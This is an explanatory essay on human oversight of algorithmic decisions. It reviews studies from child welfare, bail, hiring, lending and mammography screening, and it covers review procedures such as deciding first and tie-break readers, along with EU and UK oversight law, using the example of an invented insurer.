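Staff could have ended up closer to the correct score than to the displayed one without noticing that anything was wrong. They had heard the call and could read the family's records, which still contained the correct history, so relying mainly on those sources and giving the score limited weight would have been enough. But they did give the tool some weight. After its launch, they investigated 71 percent of reports with a correct foster-care score of 18 or more, up from 58 percent, while the overall share of reports they investigated stayed at around 45 percent.

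A decision that agrees with the correct score can also be wrong, so De-Arteaga and colleagues checked what happened after investigations. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low and to 15 percent of the others. This supports the decisions to investigate, but there is no such evidence about families nobody investigated, which is the selective labels problem again.

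### Racial gaps in the same county

As mentioned earlier, call screeners in Pennsylvania narrowed the racial gap that their tool would have produced alone. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated an earlier analysis after the county sent them corrected data:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
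|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Unlike the bail study, which held the release rate fixed, this comparison doesn't hold the investigation rate fixed. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 58 percent of all children, while the workers investigated about 47 percent of Black and white children combined. Some of the difference could therefore come from the tool's stricter criterion.

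It probably doesn't explain everything, though. If the county had investigated only the 26 percent of children whose reports needed a supervisor's approval to close, the racial gap would have been 11.7 points. At the workers' rate, the tool's gap would probably fall between 11.7 and 17.9 points, still well above 7.1.

It isn't clear whether the workers' decisions were also more accurate. In the original analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent. With the corrected data, the workers were correct slightly more often than the tool, 50.4 percent to 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion from this comparison. They also argue that it measures workers' decisions against the tool's own targets, which workers don't consider the right measure.

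### A randomised trial in child protection

The best evidence that people can add something to a good algorithm comes from another US county. In a trial covering 4,681 children, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly varied whether a team of social workers could see a risk score when it discussed a report. The score ran from 1 to 20 and used the family's past contact with the agency but not the new allegation. It came without a recommendation to override, though teams could still disagree with the score.

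The researchers used hospital records to follow children whether or not their families had been investigated. Children whose teams could see the score had 21 percent fewer later hospital admissions for injury. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068), but a broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also improved, with stronger evidence (p = 0.04 in one test).

Teams with the score did not investigate high-scoring children more often than teams without it, but they chose different ones to investigate. Among children who had the highest possible score and were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams didn't have the score, and only about 0.1 above when they did. Teams with the score therefore seem to have been better at knowing when to disagree with it. Their notes suggest a reason, because they wrote more about custody,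 siblings and recent changes in the family, which the score didn't capture.

No children had their cases decided by the algorithm alone, partly because the law requires investigations of some low-scoring reports. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, using cases in which workers hadn't seen the score:

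- If the workers' decision matched what the score implied, they used the child's actual outcome.
- If workers had investigated a low-scoring child, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This favours the algorithm.
- If workers had not investigated a high-scoring child, they tried a range of assumptions about how much an investigation would have helped.

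Even with the assumption in its favour, the algorithm alone did no better than workers who had the score, unless investigations help far more than seems realistic. It wasn't clearly worse either. So the trial is much stronger evidence that the score helped the workers than that they improved on it. Deciding by score alone would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign that it would have reduced harm to them any further.

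### Hiring, credit and radiology

Managers who override hiring tests seem to do worse, like most of the bail judges. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to hire against the test's recommendations made worse hires, measured mainly by how long people stayed in the job.

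Some apparent overrides may not have been real ones, because a manager may hire someone with a low score after better applicants turn her down. Managers may also care about more than how long an employee stays. But if managers were overriding the test because they knew something useful about the applicants, you would expect the people they chose to stay longer, not leave sooner.

In a counterexample from lending, the humans were stricter than the model. LendingClub, an online lender, randomly selects some borrowers for verification, which lets a person review the algorithm's decision. According to *Second Opinions* (2026), human review led to higher interest rates even among borrowers with identical credit profiles. The reviewers' adjustments also helped predict who would default, beyond what the AI had predicted.

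A higher rate can cause a default by making a loan harder to repay, but the researchers conclude that the reviewers detected real differences in risk. They think the reviewers may also have added some caution because of their own incentives or uncertainty about the AI. So the reviewers could have been right about which borrowers were riskier and still have charged too much on average.

Whether AI predictions help radiologists seems to depend on what other information they have. In the experiment described earlier, access to an AI's predictions didn't improve their average performance. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, the same research found that the predictions made correct decisions more likely only when radiologists also received contextual information. This fits the child-protection results, where workers knew about the new allegation, which the score didn't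 reflect.

### When overriding is likely to help

The AI was right in about six of every ten disagreements in Berger and colleagues' datasets, so reviewers need a particular reason to override a model of that quality. According to Grimon and Mills, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that people and algorithms are more likely to do better together when the people have more expertise in the task than the algorithm and know where they have the advantage.

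Private information is probably the best reason to override, but having it isn't enough. The low-skill bail judges saw the same reports as the high-skill ones, but the extra details seem to have made the low-skill judges' decisions worse. A reviewer should be able to name a fact the model lacks and explain why it changes the likely outcome. A judge who detains someone for having no telephone number can name a fact, but that fact barely predicts misconduct.

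Reviewers also need a way to tell when a model has gone wrong. The staff in Allegheny County could compare the score with the family's records, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people who started after its launch would do as well. An insurer that saves time by showing reviewers the score without the claim file would remove their best chance of catching a fault.

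Feedback should help in principle, but bail judges get little of it, partly because the judge who handles a new arrest usually isn't the one who released the defendant. The economists suggest regularly telling judges about the characteristics of people who committed misconduct after release. But if judges hear only about these cases, they will learn about their lenient mistakes and never about their harsh ones, which could make them stricter without making them more accurate. Courts can't easily correct this by releasing people at random. An insurer can check for both kinds of mistake at low cost by fully investigating random samples of the claims its reviewers want to reject and of those they want to pay.

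Restricting overrides to the most skilled reviewers is difficult because those reviewers are hard to identify. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the bail study's estimates were generally too imprecise to show how well an individual judge performed. An insurer with fewer claims per reviewer would probably reward some lucky reviewers and restrict some good ones. It could more reliably compare types of override across the whole department, such as those based on a new document and those based on a general impression of the customer.

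## How review procedures and laws handle disagreement

An insurer that can't tell which reviewers override well can still choose the procedure they all follow. It can decide whether reviewers judge a claim before they see the model's recommendation, what the screen shows them, and how far they may adjust the recommendation. It can also decide what they must do to override the model and who else looks at a disputed claim.

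### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer who must record her own decision before seeing the model's recommendation has to read the file, so she should be more likely to notice when the model is wrong. Psychologists call a step like this a cognitive forcing function because it interrupts quick, automatic judgment.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing steps with online workers and analyzed data from 199 of them. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate to replace. A simulated AI picked the right one 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

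| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient when the AI was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps helped people resist bad advice but hardly changed their overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67 percent of the time with a forcing step. If people responded the same way to other AIs, forcing steps would raise accuracy by about 7 percentage points with an AI that was right half the time and lower it by about 4 points with one that was right 95 percent of the time.

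The three steps worked about equally well, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than a simple delay. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's assessment may not protect the final decision. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people to judge three defendants from witness testimony, with an AI whose assessment contradicted the testimony in the last case. Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66 percent were right, compared with 37 percent of those who had already seen it. But once the first group saw the assessment too, only 43 percent gave the right final answer. Only 10 of the 74 people in that group adopted the AI's verdict, while 32, by subtraction, settled on a "medium" probability of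 guilt, so the bad advice left more people unsure than it persuaded.

Professionals who commit to an answer may rarely change it when an AI disagrees. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings with the image, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those eight changed 5 percent of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. The AI alone was 94 percent accurate, compared with 91 percent for the radiologists who saw its findings immediately and 90 percent for those who decided first. Both groups took about 190 seconds per image.

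Other studies of clinicians have had mixed results. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians were most accurate when they received the advice after making their own diagnosis, and they became better at telling good advice from bad. *The Devil's Advocate* reports that, among 30 specialists diagnosing swallowing disorders, deciding first helped in cases of medium difficulty but could hurt in hard ones, where advice that later contradicted them seemed to threaten their professional identity. Three forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, according to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026).

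People's confidence in their first answer may explain some of the variation. In an exploratory analysis of 27 people solving puzzles, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42 percent. Someone with a 50 percent chance of switching would have about a 25 percent chance if she were two points more confident.

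With a strict model, having reviewers decide before they see its recommendation will therefore tend to preserve their existing practice, whether or not that practice is good. Reviewers who routinely pay late claims will record "pay" and stick to it. If the insurer wants these first decisions only to track the model's influence, collecting them on a random tenth of claims would be enough.

### Showing a score, an action or a reason

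The same information can influence decisions more when a model presents it as a recommended action than as a description. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI. When a biased model recommended an action, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the model only attached a descriptive flag to the case, their decisions remained unbiased.

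Flags worked better there because the model was biased and flags influenced decisions less. They would presumably also influence decisions less when the model was right. An insurer that replaced "reject" with "no document confirms the date of loss" should expect more overrides of both good and bad recommendations.

An AI that only tells people what to avoid can still steer them away from good choices. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared an AI that recommended a treatment, one that listed options to consider and one that listed options to avoid. The one that listed options to avoid had the least effect overall, but when it wrongly warned against good plans, the share of participants choosing those plans fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent.

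It's less clear whether a recommendation adds much to a good summary of the case. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) collected 816 decisions about blood transfusions and brain surgery for trauma patients. Accuracy varied with the kind of help people received, but the difference between an AI summary alone and a summary plus a recommendation could easily be chance (p = 0.15), as could the difference between the summary alone and no AI (p = 0.33).

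Reasons help when people can check them easily. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people will examine an explanation if doing so is worth the effort. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice was easier than solving the problem alone. A reviewer can check "filed on day 34" in seconds, but to check "the staining suggests a slow leak", she has to examine the photographs and the plumber's note, which is most of the work of deciding the claim herself. A reason like the second may persuade her without helping her find a mistake.

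### Letting reviewers adjust the output

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated Dietvorst and colleagues' follow-up test of whether people prefer a model they can adjust. When participants could adjust the model's predictions within a limit, 73.9 percent chose to rely on it, compared with 51.1 percent when they couldn't. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference (63.9 percent against 60.2).

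These figures measure willingness to use a model, not accuracy. A limit on adjustments reduces both the harm and the good a reviewer can do. Suppose the model estimates a repair at £6,000 and the reviewer may change that by up to 10 percent. If £6,000 is right, she can't be wrong by more than £600. But if the true cost is £10,000, she can correct only £600 of the £4,000 error.

Reviewers can't partly adjust a decision to reject or pay a claim, but the insurer could get a similar effect by using the model's scores. Reviewers could decide freely on claims that score close to the cut-off and need a colleague's agreement on those further away. This would suit disputes about how much evidence is enough, but it would work badly when facts are missing, because a model that hasn't seen a crucial document may score a sound claim far above the cut-off.

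### Requiring reasons or approval

Having to give a reason should make a reviewer look for a fact that the model lacks. The insurer can also require reasons for accepting adverse recommendations, so that it doesn't reward her for agreeing with the model. Requiring reasons doesn't guarantee careful decisions on its own, as the immigration office's unread worksheets showed.

Free text also tends to produce stock phrases, such as the "flight risk" of Kentucky's judges. A short list of reasons would be more useful to the insurer:

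- The model lacked a fact or got one wrong.
- The facts are right, but the evidence is too weak to reject the claim.
- The clause doesn't cover these facts.

The insurer could then distinguish between disputes about facts, evidence and rules. Reviewers may pick whichever reason is quickest, so someone needs to compare a sample of their answers with the files.

Requiring a supervisor's approval adds a second person, but a supervisor who is told that the model recommended rejecting a claim and the employee wants to pay it may defer to either one rather than judge the claim independently. Refusing also protects her from blame. Approval takes time, which a nurse with a deteriorating patient may not have. Requiring it in only one direction, as Allegheny County did for closing high-scoring reports, makes sense if mistakes in that direction are worse. An organisation that does this has made its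 standard stricter and should say so in its written policy.

### Sending conflicts to a second reader

A second reader who knows neither verdict avoids that problem. Berger and colleagues simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice. The simulation recombined decisions from the researchers' ten datasets, so no organisation ran the procedure.

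In all ten datasets, the tie-break procedure was more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. When people received correct advice that contradicted their first answer, they adopted it only 34 percent of the time, while an independent second person agreed with the AI in 71 percent of such cases. The procedure did worse than advice when the AI was wrong. People who received incorrect advice kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time. The second person rejected the AI's incorrect answer only 47 percent of the time, because people and AI often find the same cases hard.

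Overall, the procedure was about 10 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If those gaps stayed constant, the procedure would be more accurate on average whenever the AI was right more than about 53 percent of the time. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

For the invented insurer, the benefit of a second review depends almost entirely on whether the second reviewer judges claims differently. The table compares the original example, in which everyone ranks claims in the same order, with a version in which all mistakes are unrelated.

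| Per 1,000 claims | Same ranking | Unrelated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Claims needing a second reviewer | 93 | 183 |
| Wrong decisions by one reviewer alone | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong decisions with the tie-break | 65 | 21 |

If the second reviewer uses the same ranking as the first, they agree every time, and the insurer pays for 93 extra reviews that change nothing. The same would happen if the whole department had drifted from the manual, because a second reviewer who also forgives late claims would side with the first against the model's recommendation on all of them.

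### The safety net in German breast screening

Breast screening already had a procedure for disagreement between people. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when 12 screening sites added AI to this system. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists could choose whether to use software with two AI features. One tagged clearly unsuspicious scans as normal. The other, the "safety net", showed nothing until the radiologist had made a decision. If she called a scan normal and the AI rated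 it highly suspicious, the software showed a warning that marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

| | Number | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened with AI support | 260,739 | n/a |
| Scans the AI found highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Warnings shown, after a radiologist called the scan normal | 2,233 | 56% |
| Warnings accepted | 1,077 | 48% |
| Women recalled | 541 | 50% |
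| Cancers found | 204 | 38% |

About one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. A similar share of the drug alerts sent to the emergency doctors in Seoul were appropriate, and the doctors failed to follow more than half of those. We don't know how many correct warnings the German radiologists rejected, but they clearly didn't dismiss warnings out of habit.

Several features of the design may have helped. Fewer than 1 percent of screenings produced a warning, and each warning marked a place in the image that the radiologist could check. Accepting a warning didn't commit the radiologist to recalling the woman, since the consensus conference still had to agree. The warnings also seem to have added little reading time. The median was 99 seconds for safety-net scans and 30 seconds for scans without any AI verdict. An extra 69 seconds per warning adds up to about 43 hours in total, or 13 minutes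 per cancer found, not counting the conferences and further tests.

Radiologists were sometimes stricter than the AI. They sent 8,032 scans that the AI had tagged as normal to a consensus conference. This led to 1,905 recalls, which found 20 cancers. The cancer rate was 1 percent among these recalls, compared with 38 percent among recalls made after radiologists accepted an AI warning. If radiologists had followed the AI's "normal" tags, they would have spared 1,885 women an unnecessary recall but missed the 20 cancers, at least until later.

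Eisemann and colleagues estimate that AI-supported screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without AI, and recalled slightly fewer women. The 204 cancers found through the safety net amount to 0.8 per 1,000, close to that difference. The researchers say radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the other radiologist might have caught some. The additional cancers could also include slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the woman.

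The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody randomly assigned scans to the AI group, and some radiologists used the AI software to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to other software for the rest. The researchers adjusted for this, and their result held up in many checks, but several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the software.

Nobody yet knows whether the radiologists were right to reject the other 1,156 warnings. The rejected warnings didn't lead to further tests, so any cancer would appear only later. The researchers plan to check after two to three years. If 2 percent of the rejected warnings prove correct, the radiologists will have dismissed about 23 cancers.

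A screening programme can also have other people review conflicts. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, used AI as an extra reader after the usual two and sent the scans it flagged to further human review. The extra review found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women. Under this arrangement, the original radiologists don't have to admit a mistake, but they also don't learn of it unless someone tells them.

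### Learning from logged overrides

An override log is most useful if it records the reviewer's first answer where there is one, the model's score, the clause, the final decision and the reason. A blind panel can then judge a sample of the conflicts. Suppose the insurer does this for three clauses, each with 100 flags and 40 overrides:

| Clause | Panel sides with the model | Panel sides with the reviewer | Panel splits | Likely response |
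|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late filing | 36 | 4 | 0 | Retrain reviewers, or write an exception into the manual |
| Missing receipt | 4 | 36 | 0 | Raise the cut-off for this clause |
| Gradual damage | 8 | 8 | 24 | Rewrite the clause |

The override rate is 40 percent for all three clauses. If a manager set a target of 20 percent, reviewers would have to make 20 fewer overrides under each clause. For missing receipts, at least 16 of those would have been correct, so the insurer would reject at least 16 sound claims.

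Schoeffer and colleagues define final accuracy as the share of decisions in which people follow correct recommendations or override wrong ones. The model's own accuracy is the share in which they follow correct recommendations or override correct ones. Subtracting the second from the first leaves:

final accuracy − model's accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides

Reviewers improve on the model only if more than half of their overrides are correct, however many they make. For every 100 flags, they make 32 more correct decisions than the model when the flag is for missing receipts, and 32 fewer when it is for late filing.

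To choose the new cut-off for missing receipts, the insurer needs the panel's verdicts on both followed and overridden recommendations, grouped by score. Suppose the panel finds breaches in 5 percent of claims with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, in 12 percent between 0.3 and 0.4, and in 27 percent between 0.4 and 0.5. If the insurer thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, it should reject claims with at least a 20 percent chance of a breach, which puts the cut-off at about 0.4.

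The right threshold can also change when a model moves to a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes Google's mammography system, which performed well on past scans from Britain's National Health Service. When the researchers ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate its threshold because the new scans differed from the past ones.

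Feeding overrides directly back into the model as corrections would be a mistake. In the example, the model would become more accurate about missing receipts, but it would also learn to stop applying the 30-day limit.

### What European and British law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

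The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes many tools for credit scoring, hiring, border control and courts, as well as pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance. It doesn't cover models that assess home insurance claims. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

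Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to override a system but doesn't specify when they should. A lender whose staff accepted every recommendation could still comply, as long as they really could have rejected them. A strict limit on overrides would be harder to defend, because staff who had used up their quota could no longer override the model. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, the Act also requires two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

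Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Such decisions are allowed in some cases, for instance when they are necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

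Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under European regulators' guidance, an organisation can't avoid it by having someone simply approve each output. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice also held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Calling an output a prediction instead of a recommendation may therefore not exempt it from the law.

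Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it. The Act allows more automated decisions than before but keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says that for a review to be meaningful, reviewers should weigh the recommendation against all the available information, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

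A high rate of agreement alone can't show whether reviewers are checking recommendations carefully. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2 percent of the time. They also cite figures showing that only about 18 percent of the prisoners it rated high risk reoffended. That combination is worrying, but staff who carefully checked an excellent model would also agree with it about 97 percent of the time. A regulator would learn more from measuring how long reviewers spend on each file and testing whether they catch recommendations known to be wrong.

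### Whether people can do what the rules ask

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that most rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do reliably. He argues that these policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe and by shifting responsibility from the agencies and companies that chose them to front-line staff.

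Some of the evidence supports him. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did worse than the algorithm they could override. When the AI was wrong, Buçinca and colleagues' participants did worse than people who had no AI, even with a forcing step. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* makes a similar case and cites the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails.

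People's ability to oversee an algorithm may depend on the procedure. Child-protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial seemed to know when to disagree with a score, probably because they had information the score didn't reflect. Under the tie-break procedure, no one has to detect the AI's mistakes, because the second person only has to judge the case. The Straits Times also points to airlines, which train pilots in how automation fails and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally.

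Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. A customer who filed late because he was in hospital may reasonably want to explain this to someone who can change the decision, even if reviewers make slightly more mistakes than the model. This is a good argument for appeals but a weaker one for having a person approve every recommendation, because most of those reviewers never speak to the customer.

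Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone, so his disagreement with defenders of human oversight is largely about the burden of proof. Article 14 requires designers to make effective oversight possible, but doesn't clearly require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch.

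Before launch, an agency could test fairly cheaply whether staff catch wrong recommendations. It could take 1,000 closed cases whose correct outcomes it knows, attach wrong recommendations to 100 of them, half too harsh and half too lenient, and attach correct recommendations to the rest. Staff would then decide all 1,000 under the planned procedure. If they corrected 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations and overrode few of the correct ones, the agency would have good evidence that its safeguard works. If they corrected only 20, it would need a better procedure or a better model.
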